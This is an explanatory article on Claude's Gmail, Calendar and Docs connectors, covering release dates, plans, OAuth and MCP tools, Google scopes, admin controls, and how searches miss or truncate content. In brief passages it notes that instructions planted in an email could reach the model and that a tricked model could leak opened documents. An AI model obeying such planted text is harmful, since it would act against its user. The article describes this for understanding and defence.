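# Claude's integration with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs

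## What Anthropic released, and when

Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, can answer questions from a user's email, calendar and documents once the user connects a Google account. Anthropic introduced most of this in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), which gives the example of asking Claude to gather last week's meeting notes, identify action items in the email threads that followed, and search relevant documents for more context. Claude's answer includes citations to the emails and files it used, so the user can check those sources.

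Claude can now send emails, add meetings to a calendar and edit documents for a user, but these abilities came at different times. Anthropic opened the connection to Gmail and Google Calendar on April 15, 2025 as a beta, a version released while still in development. The Research feature, which runs many searches on one question and returns a cited report, came out the same day. On August 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude could send Gmail messages and manage files in Google Drive. Direct editing of Google Docs, Sheets and Slides followed on October 6, 2026.

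### The basic terms

Google Workspace is Google's set of work applications. The relevant ones are Gmail, Calendar, Drive (file storage), Docs (text documents), Sheets (spreadsheets) and Slides (presentations).

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of text. The model can't see anyone's inbox on its own. Claude reads from or acts in an outside service through a connector. Anthropic first called this an integration, and the older word still appears on many of its pages. The user turns a connector on and signs in to Google to grant access.

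A connector gives the model a list of named operations, called tools. In Anthropic's connector directory, the *Gmail* entry lists `search_threads`, `get_thread`, `create_draft`, `reply` and `send_message`, among others. The *Google Calendar* entry includes `search_events`, `suggest_time`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. When the model needs something from the account, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names one of these tools and fills in details such as search terms. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

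The meeting-notes example would take several tool calls. Claude might use `search_events` to find last week's meetings, search Drive for notes with matching titles, use `search_threads` to look for emails about those meetings, and then open the longest exchange with `get_thread`. It can't plan the whole sequence in advance, because the calendar results determine what to search for in the email. A model that calls tools in a loop like this, choosing each step based on the results so far, is an agent. Anthropic described Research this way in 2025, as multiple searches that build on each other.

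Claude's integration could at first only read data, and much of Anthropic's work on it since 2025 has been adding tools that can make changes. For example, a call to `search_threads` only reads the mailbox, while a call to `send_message` sends an email.

### From a pasted link to a searchable inbox

Claude's first link to Google was much narrower. In November 2024, Fla reported in *Claude makes content sharing easier with direct Google Docs linking* that users could add a Google Doc to a conversation by pasting its link or choosing it from a list of recent documents. They could also add it to a project, a workspace in Claude that keeps files and conversations together. Anthropic's support page at the time, *Using the Google Drive Integration*, lists the limits. Claude took only a document's main text and ignored images, comments and suggested edits. Documents could be no larger than 10 MB.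 Sheets and Slides didn't work, and users had to convert Word files to Google Docs first.

The link stayed live, so if the user edited the document later, Claude would get the new version. But the user had to know which document held the answer, and that is often difficult.

On April 15, 2025, Anthropic added Gmail and Google Calendar to Claude's existing Google Docs link. Claude could now search email, review documents and see calendar commitments without the user uploading anything. Landi (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude AI can now search your Gmail inbox for you*, reported the launch the same day, which confirms the date independently of Anthropic's page.

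Research could draw on both the web and the connected Google account, and most of Anthropic's examples depend on using both. A sales team preparing for a client meeting could have Claude go through past correspondence and calendar invitations and look up recent news about the client's company. A parent could have it pick out important commitments from email and the family calendar, then check them against the school's published calendar and the weather forecast. Large organizations also got cataloging, which indexes their documents so that Claude can find a passage without anyone naming the file.

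These integrations were read-only. Digital Watch's *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs* noted at the time that Claude could not send emails or schedule events. Anthropic's support page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, said the integrations did not support creating or modifying emails or calendar events, which rules out drafts too.

### Drafts and calendar changes

Sometime before August 2026, Claude became able to save email drafts in Gmail and to create, change and delete calendar events. Anthropic does not appear to have published a dated notice of either change, so the best available date is a range.

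Both abilities arrived sometime between the launch in April 2025 and mid-August 2026. The support page that ruled them out is undated, so the range has to begin at the launch. The end of the range comes from a guide published by Fyxer, a company that sells an email assistant. *Claude Gmail integration* (O'Callaghan) says Claude could write a reply and save it as a draft, and could create, update and delete calendar events, but the user had to send every email from Gmail. The guide is also undated, but it cites a 2026 survey and must predate the August release that made it wrong.

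Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise*, published on February 24, 2026, lists Google Workspace (Calendar, Drive and Gmail) among its "new connectors", although Claude had been connected to all three for most of a year. Anthropic may have called them new because it had rebuilt them with more tools, in which case February 24 could be the date of that update. But this is a guess, because the announcement doesn't mention drafts or calendar events.

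Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run from August 2025 to November 2026, have no entry for Gmail drafts or for changes to Google Calendar. Their absence is weak evidence, because the notes also omit the August 18 and October 6 releases, which certainly happened. The notes do include the equivalent change for Microsoft's email and calendar, in an entry of July 7, 2026. An entry of September 3, 2025 announces that Claude can draft calendar events, but it concerns Claude's phone apps, which work with other apps on an iPhone or Android device, and not the Google connector.

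### Sending email and managing files, August 2026

Powerdrill's *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), a software vendor's guide, dates the next announcement to August 18, 2026 and notes that both connectors already existed. The announcement was posted on X, and the press covered it the next morning. According to Gangwar's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Google Drive* (2026), Claude could now both draft and send an email reply when a user asked. In Drive, it could now share, move and delete files.

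In August 2026, Claude became able for the first time to send an email without the user pressing send in Gmail, though it could already make other changes in a Google account. Gangwar wrote that Claude could previously check and summarize email but not respond, which is right about sending but leaves out drafts. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* was closer. It said the connector had for some time helped people manage their inbox, calendar events and Drive, and called sending the "notable omission".

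Most of the public reaction concerned that last point. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* collected replies from people who worried about messages going to clients without being checked first. By default, Claude asks for approval before sending anything, but users can loosen that setting.

### Editing Docs, Sheets and Slides, October 2026

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic released two products that are easy to confuse because both let Claude edit the same files. Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) covers both.

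Claude for Google Workspace is an add-on that opens Claude in a sidebar beside the user's open Docs, Sheets or Slides file, where it can see which text, cells or slides the user has selected. With the new Docs, Sheets and Slides connectors, the user starts in Claude and either pastes a link to a Google file or asks for a new one. On supported setups, the file opens in a pane beside the conversation. Anthropic suggests starting from Claude when the file doesn't exist yet or the work spans several files.

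Before this release, Franzen (2026) explained in *You can now open Claude directly in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides*, Claude could already perform operations on files in Drive, but it did not show a document and edit it live next to the conversation. Other companies had sold add-ons that brought Claude's models into Google's applications, but this was the first from Anthropic. For ordinary users, the change is mostly a convenience. Sood (2026), in *Claude just made one of its biggest moves against Gemini yet*, recalled having to ask Claude to rewrite a paragraph, copy the result into the document, fix the formatting, and repeat the process for the next paragraph. Gemini is Google's own assistant, which Google builds into the same applications.

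### Who can use what

Anthropic offers Claude on a free plan and on paid plans for individuals (Pro, Max and Ultra) and organizations (Team and Enterprise). Ultra was part of Max until October 30, 2026, so "Max" in older announcements covers both. The table lists the plans that had access to each release when it came out.

| Release | Plans at release | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Docs link, November 2024 | Pro, Team, Enterprise | Fla |
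| Gmail and Calendar beta, April 15, 2025 | All paid plans | Anthropic |
| Research, April 15, 2025 | Max, Team and Enterprise, in the United States, Japan and Brazil | Anthropic |
| Cataloging, April 15, 2025 | Enterprise | Anthropic |
| Sending Gmail messages, August 18, 2026 | Paid plans | Schoon; TechRadar |
| Add-on for Docs, Sheets and Slides, October 6, 2026 | All paid plans | Anthropic |

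In April 2025, a Pro subscriber could have Claude search Gmail but could not run Research. A Max subscriber in Germany could not run Research either, because it was limited to three countries. Anthropic gave no reason for the choice of countries, but Claude's web search, which Research relies on, was available in the same three at that point. The announcement did not limit the Google connection by country. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude can now read your emails* reported the same difference in availability between the two features.

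It is less clear whether free users have access today. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier* reported that Anthropic opened connectors to them in February 2026, and 9to5Mac listed the Google Workspace applications among those they could now connect. Anthropic's current support page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, also describes the Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors as "available for all users". But Anthropic's separate connector documentation lists only the paid plans for Gmail and Calendar.

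The support page is probably right. Both documentation pages also describe their connectors as read-only, which has been false for Gmail since August 2026 at the latest and conflicts with the Calendar tools in Anthropic's directory. Both pages name the Ultra plan, so someone must have edited the list of plans around the end of October or later, but that person may have just added "Ultra" wherever "Max" appeared without checking anything else.

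Free users may not be able to send email through the Gmail connector, even if they can connect it. Schoon and TechRadar both reported in August that sending was limited to paid plans, but neither quoted Anthropic on this. Anthropic's support page lists sending among the connector's abilities without limiting it to particular plans. It is also unclear whether free users can use the Docs, Sheets and Slides connectors. The "all users" sentence names only Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and in October Anthropic specified which plans could use the add-on but not which could use these connectors.

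On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner, who administers the organization's Claude account, has to enable the Google connectors before any member can sign in to them. Since May 28, 2026, according to the release notes, Enterprise administrators can also choose which connectors, and which tools within a connector, each role can use. One employee may therefore be able to send email through the Gmail connector while a colleague on the same plan can only search.

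## How a Google account is connected to Claude

According to Anthropic, a user connects Gmail by selecting it in Claude's connector directory and signing in to Google. Claude can then search the user's mailbox in any conversation where the user has turned the connector on. On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner makes Gmail available to members, but this doesn't give Claude access to anyone's email.

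### Signing in

The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. Claude sends the user's browser to Google's sign-in page, where the user enters the password. Google then shows a consent screen that names the application and lists the permissions it requests. Each permission is called a scope in OAuth. For example, `gmail.readonly` lets an application view a user's messages and settings.

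If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to a fixed address at Anthropic with a short-lived code. Anthropic's servers exchange the code for the credentials that Claude will use from then on. The code could leak as it passes through the browser, so Claude protects every sign-in with a technique called PKCE, according to Anthropic's guide for connector developers. Claude generates a random secret at the start of the sign-in and sends Google only a hash of it, a scrambled form that can't be turned back into the original. Claude must present the secret itself to exchange the code, so someone who has only the code can't use it.

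Google issues two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. Claude sends the access token with every request for data, as proof that the user agreed, and the token expires after an hour. Claude uses the refresh token only to get a new access token, either up to five minutes before the old one expires or when a service rejects it. A leaked access token therefore soon stops working, and Claude sends the longer-lived refresh token much less often.

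The refresh token lets a user connect an account once and still ask about email weeks later. But Google notes that refresh tokens can expire too, because of something the user did or a policy setting. The user then has to sign in again.

### Taking access away

A user can end the connection in either Claude or Google. Anthropic says to open the connector's details in Claude and select "Disconnect". In Google, the user finds Claude on the account's connections page and chooses "Delete all connections". Anthropic recommends the Google page to people who still have trouble after disconnecting in Claude, which suggests that disconnecting there doesn't always clear everything on Google's side. Removing Claude at Google is more reliable because Google decides whether to accept the tokens.

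Switching a connector off in the chat menu only stops Claude from using its tools. The user hasn't withdrawn any permission and can presumably switch the connector back on without signing in. Email that Claude has already brought into a chat stays there after any of these steps, until the user deletes the chat.

### How Claude learns which tools exist

The access token lets Claude make requests, but Claude also needs information about which requests Google will accept. Its connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. Anthropic's *General questions* describes MCP as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. With MCP, Google can build one connection to Gmail and offer it to every chatbot that supports the standard.

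An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions as tools. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that communicates with the server. The client requests the tool list, and the server returns each tool's name, description, and inputs. The application passes this information to the model.

The descriptions advise the model on when to use each tool. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* recommends `get_thread` for whole conversations in its description of `get_message`, which retrieves a single email. The description also gives examples of user requests that suit `get_message`, such as a question about the attachments in an email from HR.

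The client sends the model's tool calls to the server. A call to retrieve one email looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_message",
    "arguments": { "messageId": "18f0c2a94b7d" }
  }
}
```

The access token goes in a separate header. Google requires the token to include a scope that covers the tool, and any one of four scopes is enough for `get_message`. The server then returns the message's sender, recipients, subject, date, labels and body, plus the file names of any attachments.

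### Whether Claude uses Google's server

Google runs MCP servers for its own products. According to Google's *New* (2026), their public preview for developers began on May 1, 2026, and covered Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Chat and contacts. Google now documents nine servers, one for each product, including Docs, Sheets and Slides.

The Gmail connector in Claude's directory very probably runs on Google's Gmail server. Timms (2026) reported in *Gmail MCP* that, as of October 14, 2026, the directory named Google as the connector's maker and gave the address of Google's server. Timms co-founded a company that sells another way to connect Gmail to Claude, so these details are worth checking against Anthropic's and Google's own pages.

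The tool names are strong evidence that Claude uses Google's Gmail MCP server. Anthropic's directory entry lists 24 tools, and 23 of them have exactly the same names as tools in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*. The other, `delete_label`, isn't in Google's guide. Some of the shared names, such as `apply_sensitive_thread_label`, are too unusual for coincidence. Timms counted 29 tools, so the entry may not display all of them. The entry doesn't give the server's address, so the matching names don't quite confirm which server Claude uses.

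Anthropic launched the connector in April 2025, more than a year before Google's preview, so it can't have worked this way from the start, at least not through anything Google offered publicly. It's unclear when Anthropic switched.

Timms also noticed that Google's developer documentation listed no tool for sending email, although Claude's connector could send it through the same server. Google's *MCP Reference* lists ten tools, which search, read, label and draft, and an earlier version of *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine, none of which send email. But the current version of that guide lists 30, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`. Either Google was late in documenting its sending tools, or it let Anthropic use them before other developers.

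If Claude's connector runs on Google's server, Google has a good deal of control over what Claude can do in Gmail. The client gets its tool list from the server, so Google could add a tool without Anthropic releasing a new version of Claude, unless Anthropic filters the list. Anthropic warns in its directory entry that it doesn't control which tools a connector's developer offers and can't verify that those tools won't change.

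People on paid plans can also add Google's server to Claude by hand, as a custom connector. They first have to register an application with Google, which calls the registration an OAuth client and issues an ID and a secret for it. Google issues a refresh token only to an application that requests offline access, meaning access while the user isn't present. Without that token, the user has to sign in about every hour. Google's guides conflict on how to request offline access. According to the Gmail guide, an application can use a standard scope named `offline_access`, but according to the guide to all nine servers, that scope alone doesn't work. Claude adds `offline_access` when a service advertises it, so if the second guide is right, people who add the server by hand may still have to sign in about every hour.

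### Why the consent screen mentions sending

The earlier version of Google's Gmail guide named two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. Google's scope documentation describes `gmail.compose` as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails." Google doesn't offer a scope for drafts alone, and even its scope for Gmail add-ons combines drafting with sending, so an application that only saves drafts has to ask for permission to send as well.

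The table shows the main Gmail scopes. Restricted is Google's strictest category, and an application that stores or transmits restricted data through its servers has to go through a security assessment.

| Scope | What it permits | Google's category | Named in Google's Gmail server guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | Restricted | Earlier and current versions |
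| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending email | Restricted | Earlier and current versions |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, writing and sending email, but not deleting it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted | Current version |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Viewing and changing settings and filters | Restricted | Current version, only for creating filters |
| `gmail.send` | Sending email | Sensitive | Neither version |

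Under the earlier guide, a user would have granted `gmail.compose`, which allows an application to send email, even though the documented server had no `send_message` tool for Claude to call. When Claude gained the ability to send email in August 2026, Google didn't need to ask users who had already granted `gmail.compose` for permission again.

The scopes also limit what someone could do with a stolen access token, because Google enforces them and accepts the token from anyone who holds it. A thief with a token that includes `gmail.compose` could send email through the Gmail API, whether or not Claude has a tool for sending. Claude's default of asking for approval before it sends wouldn't prevent this, because the thief wouldn't be using Claude.

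Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes consent screens on which users can grant some scopes and refuse others, such as allowing access to Calendar but not Gmail. But users must accept or refuse each scope as a whole, so they can't use `gmail.compose` to let an app draft emails without also letting it send them.

The consent screen is the best place to check which permissions Claude's own connectors request, because Google's guides don't list them reliably. For example, the guide to all nine servers lists only read-only scopes for Calendar, but the Calendar connector in Claude's directory can create and delete events, so it must request more than those.

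### Whose permissions Claude has

Within the granted scopes, Claude can access only what the user can access, which Anthropic describes as mirroring the user's existing permissions. This is because the access token belongs to one person's account, and Google applies that person's permissions to each call. If a colleague stops sharing a document with the user, Claude can no longer open it for that user.

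Mirroring doesn't correct mistakes in how people share files. If someone accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, every employee could already open it, but few would have come across it. Claude's search makes such a file much easier to find.

It also depends on each person using their own account, which is often not the case in Claude Tag. Claude Tag lets people on Team and Enterprise plans give Claude tasks by mentioning it in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 and still labels it a beta. An administrator can attach a Google connector to a Slack channel, and Claude then uses the account the administrator set up, no matter who asks.

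Anthropic's *Agent identity* presents this as an advantage, because "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that Claude can read and summarize a document that the person asking has no permission to open. For example, if the head of HR set up the connector with their own Google account, anyone in the channel could ask Claude what is in the HR folders or the head of HR's email.

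Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* advises administrators to create a separate Google account for Claude. The account has access only to the folders and calendars that people share with it, and Google's audit log records its activity under its own name.

The choice of account matters more because the usual setup has few other limits. Anthropic notes that an administrator who signs in through Google has no scopes to choose. By default, the first account an administrator adds for a service also works in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. An administrator can narrow this, for instance by giving a connector only to a private channel. Anthropic suggests doing this for legal work, to keep the legal channel's tools separate from an engineering channel's.

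Administrators can instead use a service account, a Google identity for software rather than a person, which lets them choose scopes such as `drive.readonly`. To read email or documents, however, the service account needs domain-wide delegation, a Google setting that lets it act as users in the organization. The administrator enters the address of the user it should act as, and that choice determines whose files Claude can see.

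Whichever route the administrator chooses, the model never holds the credential. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a proxy at the edge of the sandbox attaches the credential to each outgoing request. Someone who tricks the model into revealing all the information it has won't get the credential, though they might get the contents of documents Claude has opened. A shared account is also simpler to shut down. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* points out that revoking it ends Claude's access everywhere it was used, so nobody has to go through dozens of users' accounts.

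People can also use their own connectors in a Slack channel. Claude asks before using them, uses them only for requests from the person who connected them, and can access only what that person's account can. But everyone in the channel can read the answer. Claude checks for sensitive content before posting, but doesn't check whether the others in the channel have the same access. When the topic is sensitive, Anthropic recommends reviewing every result before it posts.

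### What administrators control

In an organization that uses both Claude and Google Workspace, the administrator of either one can block the connection. If the Google Workspace administrator hasn't allowed Claude, a user who tries to sign in may see a message that the institution's administrator needs to review it. The administrator has to find Claude among the third-party apps in Google's settings, mark it "Trusted", and wait about 15 minutes for the change to take effect. Live editing of Docs, Sheets and Slides relies on the same approval as Drive.

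Google also requires developers to declare AI agents. An OAuth client that calls one of Google's Workspace servers on a user's behalf must have the setting "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" turned on, and Google rejects calls from clients without it. Timms gave November 11, 2026 as the requirement's start date. If an application also has features that don't involve an agent, Google tells the developer to register a separate client for the agent. If Claude's Gmail connector uses Google's server, Anthropic must have made this declaration.

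The setting presumably lets Google tell an agent's requests from those of other software, though Google's Gmail guide doesn't explain the reason for it. According to the guide, administrators can decide which agents get access, require users to review an agent's actions, apply rules against leaking confidential data, and record what each agent did. A user's approval never overrides an administrator's block. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a dashboard that brings such settings together, though Google has marked some of them "Coming soon".

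Role controls added to Claude's Enterprise plans in May 2026 let an administrator allow a role to use `create_draft` but not `send_message`. This restriction applies only inside Claude. Google's `gmail.compose` scope covers both actions, so the access token that Google issued still permits sending. Anthropic announced these controls only for Enterprise, so a Team plan's Owner who wants to prevent sending altogether may have to disable the Gmail connector or ask their organization's Google administrator to block it.

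## How Claude finds answers in email, calendars and documents

Once a user connects a Google account, Claude answers questions about their email, calendar and documents by running searches and reading the results. Most wrong answers occur because a search missed something or Claude received only part of the content.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user named Priya writes on Tuesday, November 17, 2026: "Collect last week's meeting notes and list my action items." To handle her request, Claude calls tools in a loop until it writes an answer instead of another call.

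The calls below are an illustration based on the tools Google documents, not a record of a real conversation. They are a reasonable guide to what Claude does because, according to Anthropic, Google builds and runs the Drive connector, and the same is very probably true of the Gmail connector. In one of Google's own short examples for applications such as Claude, the application answers "What did Ariel say in her last email about our marketing plan?" by calling `search_threads` to find emails from Ariel and then `get_thread` to read the latest one.

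| Tool | Details the model fills in | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `list_events` | From November 9 to November 16 | Six meetings, one of them a "Budget review" with a file of notes attached |
| `search_files` | `title contains 'Budget review'` | The notes file's ID, title, owner and a snippet |
| `read_file_content` | The file's ID, with comments requested | The text of the notes |
| `search_threads` | `"budget review" after:2026/11/09` | Four email threads, with subjects, senders and snippets |
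| `get_thread` | The ID of one thread | The full text of every message in it |

The model can easily get the first call wrong. According to Google, `list_events` covers the next seven days unless the model supplies other dates, so a call without dates would return Priya's upcoming meetings instead of last week's. It also searches only her primary calendar by default, so it would miss a meeting that exists only on a shared team calendar. Google recommends requesting 10 events at a time, so if Priya had 14 meetings last week, the model would have to request a second page. `search_events` wouldn't help because it takes a topic but no dates.

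The model also uses the calendar result to identify who "my" refers to. Each event lists its attendees and marks the calendar's owner, so the model can connect Priya's name in the notes with the person asking.

The event includes a link to the notes, but the model still searches Drive for them because Google instructs models to open a file only with an ID that a search returned or the user supplied. Google also tells models to request comments when the user asks about action items, since people often assign tasks in comments. In this example, the notes contain the line "Priya to send the revised forecast by Friday."

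The model could answer at this point, since no fixed program requires it to check email next. Instead, it searches for follow-up emails using the meeting's title. One snippet, from a colleague named Tom, begins "Thanks all for a useful session." The model opens the thread and finds, several paragraphs down, that Tom has moved the forecast's deadline to Monday.

Claude then answers that Priya has to send the revised forecast by Monday, and cites both the notes and Tom's email. But it has found notes for only one of her six meetings. Claude determines when to stop, and nothing in the loop forces it to look for notes from the other five. If it stops here without mentioning those meetings, Priya may assume that her list is complete.

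Everything Claude retrieves goes into the same context window as Priya's request, so an attacker could try to give Claude instructions by putting them in an email.

### Why Claude doesn't read the whole mailbox

Claude first searches email with `search_threads`, which returns each message's subject, sender, recipients and date, plus a snippet of the body. The search returns 20 threads by default, and Google allows at most 50 per call. Claude then picks the threads that look relevant and reads them in full with `get_thread`.

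The drawback is that the model has to choose which emails to read based on their snippets. Tom's snippet didn't mention a deadline, so the model could easily have skipped his email and told Priya that her forecast was due on Friday.

Reading everything would avoid this problem, but most mailboxes are too big for the context window. Suppose a worker receives 50 emails a day on 250 working days a year, and an average email takes up 400 tokens. One year of email then comes to:

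50 × 250 × 400 = 5,000,000 tokens

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 with a context window of 1 million tokens, in beta. A year of this worker's email would fill that window five times, even without any documents. Fetching it would also be slow. At three messages per thread, the 12,500 emails form about 4,200 threads. Claude would need 84 searches to list them, at 50 threads per search, and then one `get_thread` call per thread to read them.

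A two-stage search uses far fewer tokens. If each message's entry takes 100 tokens, a page of 20 threads with three messages each takes 6,000. Opening three of those threads adds 3,600, for a total of 9,600, or about 1% of the window.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. `get_thread` returns an HTML version of each message as well as the plain text, which could make an email much longer than 400 tokens. A small mailbox might still fit in the window. *EnronQA* (2025), a set of test questions about emails from the energy company Enron, covers 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes, or about 690 per inbox. At 400 tokens per email, an average inbox would take up 276,000 tokens, just over a quarter of the window.

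A long conversation can also run out of space gradually, as Claude opens one thread after another. Since November 2025, Claude has summarized the earlier part of a chat when the chat nears its limit. This lets the user keep going, but the summary may omit details from emails Claude read early on. For an exact date or amount, it's safer to have Claude open the email again.

### Cataloging and search with an index

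With Google Docs cataloging, which Anthropic announced for Enterprise plans in April 2025, Claude indexes the user's documents before anyone asks a question, then uses the index to find relevant passages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Many systems of this kind split documents into passages and use a model to convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way and retrieve the passages whose vectors are most similar to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is:

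(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A question about "time off" can match a passage about "annual leave" even though they share no words, because their vectors can point in similar directions. Anthropic hasn't said whether cataloging uses vectors.

According to Anthropic's *Using Google Drive Cataloging on the Enterprise Plan*, cataloging covered only the text of Google Docs, up to 10 MB each. The 2025 announcement described an index of "your organization's documents", but each user had a separate index that followed their own permissions. The index could take several hours to reflect an edit or deletion, and until then Claude could answer from the old version. A live Drive search followed by `read_file_content` avoids this problem because Claude opens the current file.

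It's unclear whether cataloging still exists. Anthropic's support page for it was online in December 2025, but Anthropic's current help page for the Google connectors doesn't mention it. The release notes from November 2025 to November 2026 don't mention its retirement or a replacement, though they are incomplete. Claude can now use the Drive connector to search the contents of files without the user naming one, which is much of what cataloging was for. Anthropic may have dropped cataloging for that reason without announcing it, or may still offer it to organizations that turned it on.

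The main weakness of a basic index is that the model can't search again if the passages it retrieves don't contain the answer. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave a model tools to search a company's documents repeatedly, open them and look for text inside them. Switching from a single retrieval to repeated tool use improved results 5.9-fold, more than any other part of their design. The two approaches can also be combined, because an agent can query an index repeatedly.

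But repeated searching isn't always better. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 500 questions about a fictional technology company. The researchers used AI to generate about 500,000 company documents, including 120,000 for Gmail and 25,000 for Google Drive, and added misfiled documents, near-duplicates and contradictions. The first system ranked documents by the words they shared with the question, and the second used a vector index. Both retrieved ten documents per question. The third was an agent that searched the files with simple text commands for up to ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three.

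| Measure | Keyword search | Vector index | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required facts included in the answer | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents retrieved per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Correct answers when the question was worded differently from the document | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |

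Keyword search gave the most correct answers. The agent's answers were more complete and drew on far fewer irrelevant documents, probably because after finding one useful file, it could look for related ones nearby. The vector index did worst even on questions worded differently from the documents, which it should have handled best. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model behind it was trained on few project codenames and internal acronyms.

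Claude works as an agent like the one in this test, but it uses Google's search instead of text commands, so it could do better. The test documents were also artificial, but the general pattern probably holds at real companies, since all three systems have trouble when people describe something in different words from the ones in the file.

### When Claude finds nothing

If Claude reports that an email doesn't exist, its search may have missed it. Gmail's search tool doesn't accept questions in ordinary language, so Claude has to convert them into Gmail's search syntax, such as `from:ariel@example.com newer_than:7d`, and guess which words the email contains.

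A user might ask for the email in which the landlord agreed to lower the rent. If Claude searches for `landlord rent lower`, Gmail by default looks for messages that match all three words. An email that reads "We can do $1,850 from March" matches none of them. Adding more descriptive words makes a match even less likely. Searching for the landlord's name or address would be a good next step, but Claude may not have either.

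The connectors differ in how closely a search must match the original wording. Google describes `search_events` as a semantic search, which matches meaning as well as exact words, but it covers only the primary calendar. The text filter in `list_events` requires every search term to appear exactly as written. In Drive, Claude can search the titles or full text of files. A title search for "budget review" would miss notes from the review saved as "Q1 numbers".

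By default, `search_threads` includes archived and sent messages but leaves out spam, trash and drafts. It also identifies labels by ID, so if Claude searches for a label by the name the user sees in Gmail, the search can fail even though the label exists.

Even when a search returns results, the count can be wrong. The tool only estimates the number of results, and Google advises treating the estimate as a lower bound. The tool also returns a whole thread even if only one message in it matches. A search for unstarred messages, for example, can return a thread in which most messages are starred. An answer to "How many customers complained this month?" is therefore unreliable unless Claude has gone through every page of results and read the messages.

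Models are good at reporting that they haven't found an answer. Sun and colleagues included 20 questions that no document could answer, and all three systems handled every one correctly. But this doesn't show that a model can distinguish a document that doesn't exist from one it failed to find. In the same test, the agent missed over 40% of the documents it needed.

Users can usually help by giving Claude a sender, an approximate date, or a phrase they remember from the email. They can also ask which searches Claude tried and run a different one in Gmail themselves.

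### What Claude can't read

Claude can find the right email or file and still miss the answer if it's in a part Claude can't see. Email attachments were the biggest gap until recently. According to Anthropic's help page in late October 2026, Claude could see only information about an attachment, such as its name, not its contents. By late November, Claude could open attachments of up to about 12 MB each.

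Claude can't open email attachments for every user. In a chat, the user must have code execution and file creation turned on, which let Claude run programs and produce files. Some organizations don't have the feature, and it doesn't work where an organization has blocked Claude from reading email or requires approval each time. Claude also has to open the attachment as a separate step, because Google's `get_thread` returns only an attachment's ID, type and file name. If an email describes a contract as "basically unchanged" and Claude doesn't open the contract, it might repeat that description and miss a new fee.

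Files in Drive have other limits, which depend partly on how Claude gets the file. A user can choose a file and add it to a chat, or Claude can find it by searching. Claude converts a file that the user adds into text:

| Content | What Claude receives | A mistake this can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image inside an email or document | Nothing | Missing a date that appears only on a picture of an invitation |
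| Google Sheet added by the user | Every tab as CSV, a plain text format for tables | Missing that someone marked overdue invoices in red |
| Google Slides file added by the user | Plain text | Listing the people on an organization chart without knowing who reports to whom |
| Google file over about 10 MB added by the user | Its name and details | Guessing at the contents from the title |
| Very large file found by searching | Possibly incomplete text | Reporting that a contract has no termination clause when the clause is in the missing part |

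CSV keeps the values in a spreadsheet but loses colors, charts and formulas. Claude can add up a column of expenses, but it can't tell from the CSV whether the total in the last row comes from a formula or is a number someone typed in and forgot to update. Mistakes caused by this missing information are hard to notice because the table Claude receives is readable and looks complete.

It's also unclear whether Claude can read comments through the Drive connector. Google's `read_file_content` can return them, but Anthropic's guide to the connector says Claude can't read comments or suggested edits. Anthropic's help page says Claude can read both in Google Docs, but lists this under the separate Docs connector. The simplest explanation is that Claude gets comments only through the Docs connector, although the Drive guide may be out of date. If Priya's colleagues assigned her tasks in comments,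 it's safest for her to have the Docs connector on.

Anthropic warns that performance "may vary for large mailboxes", without saying how large. It also warns that Google's rate limits apply, which cap how many requests an application can make in a given time. Looking up one email takes a few requests, but summarizing every complaint from the past year could take hundreds. If Google refuses requests partway through, Claude may have to answer from the emails it has already read.

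Larger collections are also harder to search, even without a rate limit. Sun and colleagues repeated their test on parts of the collection, starting with 5,000 documents and increasing to the full set. As the number of documents grew, both keyword and vector search found a smaller share of the relevant ones, because more files resembled them.

### What a citation verifies

Claude's citations link to the original email, event or document when a link is available, so users can easily check that the source exists and supports the answer. They still need to open the source, because Claude can misread it and cite it anyway.

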